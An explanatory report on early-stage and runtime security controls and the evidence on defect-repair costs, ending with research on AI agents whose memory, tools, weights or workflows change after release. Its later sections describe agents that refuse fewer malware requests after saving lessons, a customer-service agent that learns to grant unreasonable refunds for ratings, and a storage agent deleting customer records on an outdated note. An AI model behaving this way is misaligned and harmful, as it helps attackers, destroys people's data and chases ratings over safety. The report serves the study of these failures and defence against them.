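# Early-stage and runtime security controls for AI systems that change after deployment

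## What shift-left security and runtime controls are

Shift-left security means moving security work to earlier stages of software development. DORA's *Pervasive security*, a guide from a research programme on software delivery, explains that the name comes from a project's schedule diagram, which runs from left to right. Design is at the left end and everyday use is at the right. A team that shifts left looks for weaknesses while designing and writing the software, instead of leaving this to an inspection just before the product ships.

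An early-stage control is a measure that a team applies before release, such as testing or a limit on what the software may access. A runtime control records, watches or blocks activity while the system is in use, or shuts the system down. Release, or deployment, is when a system or a new version of it goes into real use. When a product gets a new version every week, its developers do early-stage work on the next version while runtime controls protect the current one.

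Both kinds of control are older than modern AI. The early ones in particular are less reliable for AI systems, because these systems can change after release and end up in situations that nobody tested.

### The lifecycle as a line

A simple picture of a software project has six stages.

| Stage | What the team does | Main security controls |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Decides what the system does and what it may access | Threat modelling, limits on permissions |
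| Code | Writes the program | Code scanning, review by colleagues |
| Build | Assembles the program with components from elsewhere | Dependency checking, automatic scans that can stop the build |
| Test | Runs the program on chosen inputs | Security tests, penetration testing |
| Release | Puts the version into use | Final security review, safe default settings |
| Operation | Runs and maintains the program | Logging, intrusion detection, blocking, incident response |

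Real projects return to earlier stages of development. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes Microsoft's process as a spiral because teams often revisited the design while writing the code.

In threat modelling, a team lists what attackers could want, how they could get at it and what would stop them. Code scanning software reads a program's code without running it and flags patterns that often indicate a weakness. Dependency checking compares the third-party libraries a program uses with databases of known vulnerabilities. In penetration testing, people try to defeat the system's defences as an attacker would. Logging records what the system and its users did, and intrusion detection searches such records, or live network traffic, for signs of an attack.

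No single control is enough. In *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Black, Guttman and Okun (2021) noted that scanners raise false alarms and have trouble finding faults in access control or the use of cryptography. Testing a program by running it produces few false alarms but can't cover every input. Dependency checking has to continue after release because someone may report a vulnerability in old code at any time.

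Some runtime tools also intervene. *An Empirical Analysis of Practitioners' Perspectives on Security Tool Integration into DevOps* (2021) distinguishes tools that test software from run-time tools that prevent attacks, such as a web application firewall, which filters requests to a website. Black and colleagues describe software that monitors a running program from the inside, looking for security faults before they cause a failure.

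Early-stage and runtime controls overlap more than the table shows. A permission limit is an early-stage control because the team sets it before release, but it restricts the system for as long as the system runs. Logging is a runtime control that works only if someone has built the right messages into the program beforehand.

### How shift-left spread

Larry Smith (2001) named the idea in *Shift-Left Testing*, which is about quality assurance (QA), the department that tests software before customers get it. Developers usually finished a complete build before handing it to QA. When the security group for Tru64 UNIX, a Digital/Compaq operating system, decided to replace the log-in code, it brought Smith in on the first day. He wrote the test plan while his colleagues wrote the specification, and began coding the tests when they began coding the product.

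This helped, for example, when Smith needed to confirm that the new code had run, which a successful log-in did not prove. He asked for certain messages to be added to the system log, and this took almost no extra work. He thought the same change would probably have been impractical later in the project. He also reported that he could cut his QA hardware by at least 75 percent for most builds, because he had already run the tests on the developers' idle machines. This is one engineer's account of one project, with no comparison. It concerns bugs in general, and security was involved only because the code controlled log-ins.

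Microsoft changed its development process specifically to improve security. In December 2001, Michael Howard gave Bill Gates a copy of *Writing Secure Code* after a two-hour meeting about vulnerabilities, as Howard recalled in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). The next month, Gates sent staff a memo that made "trustworthy computing" the company's highest priority. In February 2002, the entire Windows division stopped normal development to work on security, according to Windows Central's *From a Bill Gates memo to an industry practice*. This "security push" concentrated work that belonged in every phase of a project into a short period. Microsoft then spread the work across those phases and launched the resulting process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), in July 2004, according to Steve Lipner in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*.

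Lipner and Howard describe the SDL phase by phase. A security adviser joins the product team when planning begins. Designers model threats component by component. Programmers run code scanners and fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input to make it fail. While customers try the beta version, the team holds a concentrated round of security review and testing. A central group independent of the product team then carries out a Final Security Review. If the penetration test in that review finds many bugs, the team is supposed to return to the phase that should have caught them, rather than only patch what the testers found. Microsoft's security staff rated threat modelling the most valuable part of the process.

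The early results looked good. Windows Server 2003, the first Microsoft operating system built with most of the SDL, had fewer serious security bulletins in its first year than Windows 2000, and its web server had only one serious bulletin in two years. But Lipner and Howard thought it was too early to claim proof. Microsoft both ran the programme and counted the bulletins, and the two operating systems differed in more than the SDL. Lipner and Howard also didn't expect early work to be enough, because attackers would find new methods and software that had been secure would become vulnerable. The last phase of the SDL is therefore a response process for flaws found after release.

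Releases then became faster. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) says the industry was converging on DevOps by 2008. DevOps joins the people who develop software with the people who operate it, so that small changes can go out quickly and often. Security remained separate. United States Cybersecurity Magazine (2017) described teams that finished a release and threw it "over the wall" to security, which had become the bottleneck. An author for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recalled leaving many vulnerabilities alone because fixing them slowed the release, until someone exploited one. In survey figures that the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, cites, 54 percent of companies said they had released vulnerable code to meet a deadline, and 45 percent said they had done so because they found the problem too late.

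Neil MacDonald and Cameron Haight, analysts at the research firm Gartner, had proposed a remedy in 2012 called DevSecOps, which builds security into the same fast workflow. The trade magazine Professional Security credits them with introducing the concept. In practice, it usually means automatic checks that run each time a developer submits a change. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) explains that a change that fails a check goes no further. The same survey cites a review of adoption studies which found that some attempts at adoption failed partly because the proposed solutions were often technical while the problems were organisational and behavioural.

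DevSecOps has always included more than shift-left security. *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* (2021) reviewed 54 studies and found two key recommendations, shift-left security and continuous security assessment. It also found that some older practices, such as manual code review, were still hard to automate at the pace of new releases. Gartner's *DevSecOps vs. DevOps* also describes shifting security right, into continuous monitoring and repair.

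After a May 2021 presidential order on cybersecurity, NIST revised its recommended practices for secure software development. The revision, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, 2022), calls shifting left "critically important" whatever development method a team uses. Like the SDL, the framework also covers work after release. Its practices fall into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities that remain in released software.

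The US government required its software suppliers to attest that they followed a selection of these practices until 23 January 2026. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office, called the rules "unproven and burdensome" and left each agency to decide what assurance it needs. Lipner, by then head of the industry group SAFECode, replied in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that attestation had not been especially burdensome, and that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the framework's requirements anyway. The SSDF remains available as voluntary guidance. The draft *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) kept the shift-left principle and added practices for continual improvement and reliable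 updates. In April 2026, NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page still listed version 1.1 as final, along with a finished supplement on developing AI models.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched its Secure by Design campaign in April 2023, and in May 2024 it invited software makers to sign a voluntary pledge with seven security goals. The agency's director, Jen Easterly, reported in *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem* that 68 companies signed at the start and that the number later passed 250. Because a signature is a promise, the count does not measure how secure the companies' products are.

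### Why organisations moved security earlier

Frequent releases made a long review at the end impractical, and there are two arguments for involving developers in the work instead. The first is that they know the code. When Smith found a bug, he walked over to the programmer who had written the faulty part, and repairs that used to take days often took minutes. The second is that security specialists are scarce. DORA cites one engineer's estimate that large companies have one for every 100 developers, far too few to examine every change by hand.

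Smith, however, wanted to put a specialist tester among the developers to look for bugs, because he thought programmers were, and should be, bad at finding them. Microsoft did something similar with its security advisers. An organisation can therefore move security work earlier without handing it to developers.

CISA's campaign argues that software manufacturers should take more responsibility for security. Easterly compared software with cars before seat belts, when the public blamed drivers for deaths that safer design could have prevented. In her view, the public now blames users for not installing updates when it should question the software's design. A manufacturer can remove a flaw for all its customers, who could otherwise only defend their own installations. She pointed to 13 software defects that the research organisation MITRE called "unforgivable" in 2007. After some two decades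 of shift-left advice, ten of them were still on MITRE's 2024 list of the most dangerous weaknesses.

The most common reason given for shifting left is cost. Smith wrote, "Bugs are cheap when caught young." He presented this as common knowledge and cited no study. Souppaya and colleagues state the same belief as a general principle.

### The parts of an AI system

Most of this guidance was written for ordinary programs. Black and colleagues listed machine learning among the kinds of software that need specialised testing beyond their minimum standards, but did not discuss it further. An AI system's parts help show how it differs from an ordinary program.

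An AI system is built around a model. The model's **weights** are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The **system prompt** contains standing instructions that the developer or operator places ahead of the user's request. **Tools** are functions outside the model that it can call, for example to search the web, send an email or delete a file. **Memory** is information that the system stores from past tasks and reads in later ones, without changing the weights. An **agent** is an AI system that takes actions through tools, often many in a row without human approval.

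An agent works in a loop. An ordinary program combines the system prompt, the user's request and any relevant memories into one text and passes it to the model, which produces either an answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the text and passes everything back to the model, repeating this until the task is finished. The program's code determines which tools exist and what each may access, and security staff can scan it like any other code, but which tool is used and when depends on the model's output.

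Rao and colleagues point out that an AI system may behave differently on identical input. They also point out that developers test a system's abilities and behaviour before release, known as pre-deployment evaluation, mostly in controlled settings that leave out much of real use. They count partial operation as deployment, so a trial with a few real customers counts as deployment too.

### A flaw and an action along the line

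Suppose a shop's website has a search box with a common flaw called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. The site's code inserts the visitor's text directly into a query, so a visitor who types SQL commands instead of a product name can make the database run them and perhaps print the customer list.

At the design stage, before the flaw exists, a threat model would identify the search box as a place where strangers' text enters. The team could then require programmers to pass such text to the database separately from the commands. The first chance to catch the flaw itself comes when the programmer writes the faulty line. SQL injection is among the weaknesses that scanners can find, according to Black and colleagues, and a scanner may report the exact file and line. If the programmer ignores the warning, the automatic scan at the build stage can block the change.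 During testing, a tool can send odd input to the running site and check for signs of the flaw, such as the name of an internal table in an error message. In operation, a firewall may stop an attack and the logs may record the attempt, but the flaw remains until a programmer rewrites the line.

Suppose an agent keeps a company's cloud storage tidy. In March an employee tells it that a folder is obsolete, and the agent saves this to its memory. In May another department starts keeping the only copy of its customer records in that folder. In June somebody asks the agent to free up space, so it reads its note and deletes the folder.

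A code scanner would find nothing here, since the delete tool and the memory both work as their programmers intended. Threat modelling could have helped, because a team that asked what the agent might wrongly delete could have withheld permission to delete, or allowed it only to move files to a holding area for 30 days. Testers who thought of it could have tried the agent on folders with outdated notes, though one good result would not guarantee the next. They could not have tested this note about this folder, because neither the note nor the records were there before release.

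The harmful action first appears in June, when the model requests the deletion. A blocking monitor, which checks an action before the program carries it out, could compare the request with the folder's recent activity and hold it for a person to approve. After-the-fact review, which examines logs of past actions, would find the deletion too late to prevent it, and the company could recover the deleted records only if it had kept a backup elsewhere.

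## Whether problems cost less to fix early

### Where the 100-times claim comes from

Shift-left advocates often say that a flaw that costs $1 to fix during design will cost $100 once customers are using the software. The figure goes back mainly to Barry Boehm, an American software engineer who reported in 1976 that repairs cost more the later they are made. His 1981 textbook *Software Engineering Economics* plotted this increase as a steep curve, using data from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, with a flatter line for small projects.

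Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced citations for the claim and found that nearly all led back to this book or to Boehm's related work. For two of the four original sources, they could not tell whether "cost" meant working time or money. None of the four had published its data points. According to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013), Laurent Bossavit, who wrote a book about poorly supported beliefs in software engineering, thought the evidence fell short of any reasonable standard of research.

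Boehm later qualified the claim. According to McConnell (2001), in *An Ounce of Prevention*, Boehm and Philip Papaccio in 1988 put the cost of fixing requirements mistakes that reached users at 50 to 200 times the cost of fixing them early. But Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, wrote only that a fix after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive. They added "often" because the ratio for small, noncritical systems was nearer 5 to 1. Good architecture could also limit the cost increase for large critical systems by keeping most repairs inside small modules.

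Another popular version of the claim has even less evidence to support it. It says that an error that costs 1 unit to correct during design costs 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. These ratios are usually attributed to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". In *Pressman Ratios*, Bossavit traced them to a textbook that cited course notes from 1981. He concluded that the institute was a training programme for IBM employees and did no research. Any project data used for the ratios, if they exist, are from 1981 or earlier. *Cost to fix bugs during each SDLC phase*, a guide from the security-testing vendor Synopsys, presents the institute's figures as findings. *Security-First Approach to API Pipeline Development with Zero-Trust Architecture* (2026) still says that a late fix can cost 10 to 100 times more.

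The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee also could not find the evidence that fixing problems early costs less. Its October 2024 report to the agency's director, *Secure By Design*, examined why software makers were slow to adopt secure design. The committee found nothing to show that the IBM institute was a research body, and could not tell which costs Boehm's 1988 claim included. Reports by IBM and the Ponemon Institute on the cost of data breaches did not help, because they have no figures for flaws that companies fixed before a breach.

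The committee still noted "general acceptance" that early discovery pays, and said the open question was how much to invest in it. It asked for new studies and suggested that the government might stop using cost as an argument for secure development if those studies found no measurable financial effect. General acceptance is weak evidence, since people may believe the claim because they have heard it many times. When Menzies and colleagues asked practising software engineers about 11 common rules of their field, the engineers agreed most strongly with the one that says late fixes are expensive.

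### What studies of repair effort found

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014, in fields such as banking, aviation and medical devices. The median project had six people and lasted 61 days. All used the Team Software Process (TSP), a method in which developers plan their own work, review it at every stage and log their time with a stopwatch tool.

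The study measured delay by development phase and effort in minutes of working time, excluding interruptions. Developers recorded the phase in which each defect was introduced and the phase in which it was removed. To calculate the effort per defect, the researchers divided the total time a team spent on a review or test by the number of defects removed there. The result covers finding a defect, fixing it and checking the fix. This method can exaggerate the effort of late fixes, because if a long test finds only two defects, each is assigned half the total time.

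These are the median minutes per defect that Menzies and colleagues report. A dash means that there were fewer than 30 cases.

| Phase that introduced the defect | First review | Unit test | Integration test | System test | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 | 24 | – | – | – |
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 | – |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 14 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 16 |

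The only statistically significant increase was the threefold rise for planning mistakes that lasted until unit testing. Fix times for the most time-consuming defects did not rise steeply either. For coding mistakes, the 90th percentile was 35 minutes in code review and 47 minutes in system test. Menzies and colleagues concluded that effort did not rise consistently or substantially with delay. Wilson (2021), who had taught Boehm's curve for more than twenty years, accepted the result in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, a review of the study.

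The result may not apply to teams that work differently, because TSP aims to remove risks early. Two of the researchers worked for the institute that developed TSP. The study did not grade defects by severity, and about a quarter of the fixes were changes to documentation.

The biggest gap in the evidence against the 100-times claim is that the data stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported 40-fold to 100-fold increases before delivery, so their own data should have shown a similar effect. That is a good answer to Boehm's curve, but the data don't measure the cost of repairing a system that customers are already using.

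Some studies that found steep ratios cover that later period. A 1995 report from Nortel found that patching software in the field cost far more than fixing it during system test. A 2004 study of five NASA projects produced a curve that matched Boehm's. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that late fixes on large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much as early ones. Menzies and colleagues could not check the workshop ratios because nobody had provided the raw data, a problem they found throughout the literature. The NASA paper also cited nine earlier sources in support, but only Boehm's book contained real project data, and several of the others were invented examples.

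Missing data weaken some of the contrary evidence too. NASA's Johnson Space Center reported that certain noncritical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late, but those records are unavailable.

*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (Nichols, 2020) reports more recent figures, from public data on 35 projects at three companies that used TSP. At a business intelligence company, the average fix took about 5 minutes in code review, 9 minutes in system test and more than 4 hours after release. Nearly all of that increase came after system test, where the 2016 data stop. At an avionics company, the average had already reached almost 4 hours by system test. At a design software company, it rose only from 8 minutes in code review to 33 minutes after release.

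A few very slow repairs can push up averages like these. The defects being compared also differ, and those that survive until release may have been harder to fix from the start. Computer Things' "I ****ing hate Science" (2021), a newsletter post on this research, cites an analysis in which the slowest bugs to fix involved performance or the interaction of several features. Such bugs might have been slow to fix at any stage, though the post tentatively concludes that they are easier to catch in the design.

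Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021) plots 7,000 defects from one safety-critical project. Repair time rose roughly with the square root of the number of phases between making a mistake and discovering it, so four times the distance meant about twice the time. The post adds that looking for mistakes early also takes effort. People may be unwilling to read a requirements document closely but happy to try out a running program.

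Early checks can still be worthwhile when late repairs cost only a little more. Nichols estimated that code scanning reduced total development effort, because developers could fix the scanners' findings quickly and had less to do during testing. In *The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021), a conversation about the same data, he says the scanners did not slow initial development. His estimate leaves out licences, training and any harm that defects caused users.

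### Repair and damage

Suppose the programmer at the online shop needs ten minutes to fix the faulty line of code behind the search box. The fix may take the same ten minutes after an attack, but by then someone has stolen the customer list. Studies of repair effort would show no difference between the two cases, but the security argument for fixing flaws early depends largely on preventing harm such as this theft.

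Release also makes a flaw slower to remove. According to *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026), once a product has shipped, developers must also adapt the fix to each older version they still support, schedule a release and wait for customers to install it. Sistany cites Verizon's 2026 figures on vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using. Organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of them in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. These figures cover customers installing patches and do not measure how long developers took to write them, but they show how long a flaw can stay open to attack after someone has found it.

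Most vulnerabilities never lead to a known attack. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a report that, by the end of 2025, had confirmed attacks on only about 1 percent of the vulnerabilities published that year. Damage is therefore rare, but it is sometimes enormous, and we can learn almost nothing about it from a typical repair time.

A company that makes a mistake may not bear most of the damage. The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee noted that the retailer Target lost 40 million payment card records in 2013 and was still one of the ten largest US retailers eleven years later. The software company SolarWinds had about as many customers four years after its 2020 breach as before it. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore spend less on early checks than its customers would want.

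In TechTarget's *Rethinking 'secure by design' amid slippery SecOps shifts*, the security researcher Adrian Sanabria concluded from the committee's report that businesses have much less incentive to improve security than people had thought. He wanted companies to get better at spotting attacks on running systems instead of expecting developers to become security experts. The report doesn't show which approach is better, because it did not compare the costs of early checks and runtime controls.

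### A break-even rule

A team can decide whether a check is worth running without knowing any universal ratio. Let c be the cost of the check, p the chance that it finds a flaw, and D the extra cost of handling that flaw late. The check pays, on average, if

p × D > c

Suppose a check costs $2,000 and has a 2 percent chance of finding a flaw. Fifty such checks cost $100,000 and find one flaw on average, so D must exceed $100,000.

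D is the cost of the additional repair work plus the expected damage, which is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that it happens. If a late repair costs an extra $10,000, expected damage has to exceed $90,000 for D to exceed $100,000. A successful attack would then have to cost more than $9 million if its chance is 1 percent, or more than $900,000 if its chance is 10 percent.

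The cost c should include the time staff spend on false alarms, and the chance p should cover only flaws that a later, equally cheap check would miss. Boehm and Basili raised the second issue when they asked whether a company that adopts several quality methods is paying to remove the same defects three times.

The rule also assumes that the team fixes what it finds. If it fixes only 60 percent of the flaws before release, D must exceed about $167,000. Sistany argues that the unfixed flaws are often the worst ones to leave. Teams tend to make the cheap repairs first, and the expensive ones that remain often involve the system's architecture, where an attacker can gain the most.

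Suppose the system is updated every week and the team repeats the check each time, at a cost of $104,000 a year. If every update is as likely as the first version to contain a new flaw, the threshold stays at $100,000 and the team finds about one flaw a year. But a small update will usually introduce fewer flaws than a whole new system. If p falls to 0.2 percent, the threshold for D rises to $1 million. Skipping one week's check may also only delay discovery until the next week, in which case D covers just one more week of exposure.

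Automation can bring the threshold back down. At $20 a run and the same 0.2 percent chance, D needs to exceed only $10,000. The price of a run therefore matters especially for software that changes often, and it affects how a team should divide its effort between early and runtime controls.

AI has made searching for vulnerabilities much cheaper. Pesoli and colleagues examined a search by Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI developer Anthropic. A thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most about $417 to $833 on average, but the public figures do not include how many findings were real vulnerabilities.

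Anthropic's work on the Firefox browser with an earlier model gives a better idea of the full cost. The company submitted 112 reports, and Firefox's developer, Mozilla, accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not publish what the search cost, so Pesoli and colleagues assumed that running the model cost $5,000 to $20,000 and that an expert spent half an hour to two hours checking each report. These assumptions imply roughly $480 to $3,450 per accepted vulnerability, not counting the work of writing and reviewing a patch. D would then have to exceed only a few thousand dollars. A smaller or simpler program might yield far fewer flaws for the same money.

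### What carries over to AI models

The cost argument applies to an AI system's ordinary code, such as the code that gives an agent access to a database, just as it does to a website or any other program.

The cost of fixing a flaw in the model's behaviour is harder to estimate, because there are several ways to deal with it. Retraining, which changes the weights, can require new data, a lot of computing time and another round of tests. Of these options, retraining most closely fits the usual explanation of Boehm's curve, in which an early mistake affects a great deal of later work. If a developer discovers after training that thousands of examples were wrong, correcting them does not change the model already trained on them.

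Kothari, Chandramouli and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that labels data for AI training, apply the shift-left argument to labelling in *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines*. They cite software engineering estimates that a late fix costs 4 to 100 times as much as an early one. They hypothesise that labelling follows a similar pattern but have not tested this.

Their mathematical model treats quality and cost separately. Suppose software labels images and gets 15 percent wrong. Human annotators correct 60 percent of the errors, and reviewers correct half of the rest. An automatic check that catches half of all errors then reduces the final error rate from 3 percent to 1.5 percent, whether it runs before the annotators or after the reviewers. Running it first saves human work. But if it also flags many correct labels, people waste time on those, and the early check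 can cost more than it saves.

Developers can often avoid retraining. They can change the system prompt within minutes. OpenAI changed its prompt in 2025 when GPT-4o began flattering users, and later returned users to an earlier version of the model. Developers can also add a filter, a program that blocks certain requests or answers. For flaws that these measures fix, the extra cost of a late repair may be close to zero, and a ratio of 100 makes little sense. But both measures leave the weights unchanged, so the behaviour can return when a user phrases a request differently. A new prompt can also change answers that were fine before, so the team has to pay to rerun some tests.

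The cost of delivering a fix depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts its own model can change it for every user at once, which removes most of the delay that Sistany describes. If the company has published the weights, it cannot change the copies that other people have downloaded.

Damage before repair carries over fully, and for agents it can account for most of D. The company whose agent deleted the customer records could fix the cause in a minute by removing one outdated note from the agent's memory, but that would not restore the records.

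## What can change after release

The storage agent's note about the obsolete folder was correct in March but wrong by June, although nobody had changed the note, the model or the code. A test result describes one combination of parts under the conditions of the test. To judge how long a result stays useful, a team needs a list of everything that could change.

### An inventory of change

The inventory below has eight entries. Fine-tuning, in the first row, means further training on a smaller set of examples. Retrieved data are documents the program looks up and adds to the model's input, such as a price list or a web page. The workflow is the order of steps the program follows, including any step where it calls the model again to check or choose an answer.

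| What changes | Who changes it | Version record | Earlier results in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, by retraining or fine-tuning; sometimes the system, by training itself | Usually, but a customer who rents the model may see only its name | Nearly all tests of behaviour |
| System prompt | The developer or operator | Yes, if the team stores it with its code | Tests of behaviour, including refusals |
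| Memory | The agent, while it works; users, through what they tell it | Often only the current contents | Any test with an empty or older memory |
| Tools | The operator, outside suppliers, or an agent that writes its own | Yes for the team's code; perhaps not for a supplier's service | Security tests of the tool and tests of tasks that use it |
| Retrieved data | Whoever owns the documents, including strangers on the web | Rarely for the whole collection | Tests of accuracy and of resistance to instructions hidden in documents |
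| Workflow | The developer, or software that searches for a better workflow | Yes, if it is part of the code | Tests of the whole task |
| Users | New customers, or old ones with new habits | None, though logs show past use | The choice of which requests to test |
| Other agents nearby | Other departments, customers and suppliers | Usually none that the team can see | Tests that ran the agent alone |

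For the third column, a team can ask whether it could rebuild Monday's exact system on Friday. It can usually rebuild the code, because version-control software keeps every earlier copy. Tools are harder to rebuild, because a supplier can change what its service returns while the company's connecting code stays the same. The company's version history doesn't record that change.

An agent may also save whole procedures, often called skills, for reuse. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) examines whether a saved skill is unsafe on a later task, whereas earlier safety evaluations, according to the paper, scored a prompt or file in place. A procedure for emptying a test database may be fine until the agent applies it to a live one. The inventory should therefore record which task each skill came from.

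Other agents are easy to overlook because the team may not have added them itself. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that a customer may use an agent to deal with a company's service agent. The company's system then includes an agent that the company neither chose nor tested. The report also warns that agents that pass tests separately can still fail together. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists work on unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another.

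To fill in the last column, the team asks whether the changed part could have affected the result. A scan of the agent's code doesn't depend on the agent's memory, so the scan remains valid after a new note is added to memory. A test of the model's answers depends on all the text the model receives, so changing any of that text puts the test result in doubt, though the agent may still pass if the team repeats the test.

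### Learning, updates and new situations

An AI system may behave differently after release because it has learned, because its maker has updated it, or because the same system is in a new situation. People often say the system has "changed" without distinguishing between these cases.

A system learns when using it changes something the system keeps. This is usually its memory, but some systems also change their tools, workflow or weights. Learning happens without a new release, so a team that tests only new releases will miss it.

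In an update, a developer or supplier deliberately replaces part of the system, as OpenAI did when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. An update is an obvious time for the team to test again, provided someone tells them about it.

A system faces a new situation when its users, data or surroundings change but the system itself does not. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. After Anthropic improved the models and the oversight tools, the system did much better in the company's own offices. It did badly at the offices of the Wall Street Journal, where it ordered live fish, gave away a games console and ended up more than $1,000 short. Success in the first setting did not carry over to the second, though we can't tell from these two trials which difference between the offices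 mattered.

The cases can also combine. For example, the storage agent learned something true, and another department then made it harmful to act on that knowledge.

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act nevertheless assumes that developers can draw a clear boundary around a system at deployment and that its risks then stay fairly stable. The risks do not stay stable if the system learns, even without a new release, and they can also change when a system that does not adapt meets a new situation.

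### Lessons from ordinary programming tasks

Ordinary software testing is least prepared for systems that learn after release, and researchers have begun to measure the effects of this learning. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean an agent's self-improvement going wrong in unintended ways. In their main memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through 50 ordinary programming problems. It did this for three rounds, distilling its attempts into strategies and saving them. The model's weights did not change.

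The researchers then gave the model 160 requests to write malicious software, with and without the saved material. With the material, refusals fell from 159 (99.4 percent) to 87 (54.4 percent). The attack success rate, the share of requests that got the harmful result, rose from 0.6 percent to 20.6 percent. The remaining responses were neither refusals nor successes. The agent had also become more useful, solving 60 percent of 50 programming problems, up from 46 percent.

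In the "before" test, the system prompt only described the model as a helpful coding assistant. The "after" prompt also encouraged it to learn from past successes and use the saved strategies. The fall in refusals could therefore come from the lessons, this encouragement or the longer text.

Shao and colleagues later told the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide independently. Its refusal rate rose to 66.9 percent, regaining 12.5 of the 45 percentage points it had lost, and attack success fell to 13.1 percent. The agent still solved 60 percent of the programming problems. The way a prompt introduces memories evidently matters, but most of the effect remained.

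Another experiment tested shortcuts instead of malware. The researchers wrote 40 cases in which an agent's records made a bad shortcut look successful. One medical agent, whose records favoured reassurance, suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. In one run, a judge model marked 14 of GPT-5's 40 responses as unsafe, and 39 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Without the records, none of the models tested gave an unsafe response. The researchers wrote the records to favour the shortcut, so these figures do not measure how often real use would produce such records.

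In a simulated customer-service desk, an agent built up a bad record by itself. It behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had come to associate refunds with good ratings. A test at round 50 would have found the agent safe, but that result would have been out of date within ten rounds.

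### Changes to tools, weights and workflow

Shao and colleagues also tested agents that write their own tools. In each of 25 cases, the agent first got a harmless task that gave it a reason to write a tool, such as unpacking an archive. It then got a similar but risky task, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a file path designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases on average, either because the tool had a flaw or because the agent left out a necessary check when the tool was sound. The rate for everyday tool-making is probably lower, since the researchers built every case around a known type of vulnerability and the prompt promised rewards for creating helpful tools.

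Tools built from outside code were also a problem. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked models to turn each project into a tool. The best model refused only 7.28 percent of the 371 samples, but the prompt had told the models to rely mainly on each project's description and not on its code. When asked to assess safety first, the same model refused 69.0 percent. Most of its original failures therefore came from not checking the code, although it still accepted almost a third of the malicious samples after being told to check.

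To study changes to the weights, the researchers tested four models that had trained themselves by inventing and solving programming puzzles. On a standard set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The researchers also ran the malware test on two of the models, and the refusal rate fell from 31.3 percent to 0.6 percent for one and from 32.5 percent to 5.0 percent for the other. They inspected one model's training data and found only harmless programming tasks. All four models had weak safeguards to begin with, so the decline may differ in size for a model with thorough safety training.

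Even a harmless-looking workflow can make a system refuse fewer harmful requests. An automated search for a better way to solve programming tasks produced a workflow that makes three attempts and chooses among them, and refusals of malware requests fell from 36.3 percent to 5.6 percent. The choosing step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a malware request was often the most harmful one.

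### Whether the lessons themselves are to blame

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) addresses one of the doubts about the coding agent. It reports an experiment on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents saved lessons only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household, and their weights never changed. The researchers then gave them harmful tasks. With a fixed set of lessons, attack success rose for every model on all three safety tests, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points.

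To test whether longer prompts caused the rise, they replaced the lessons with extra system instructions of about the same length. The lessons in this comparison were ones the agents had collected as they worked. These are the attack success rates on 100 harmful browser tasks.

| Model | No lessons | With lessons | Longer instructions, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
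| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

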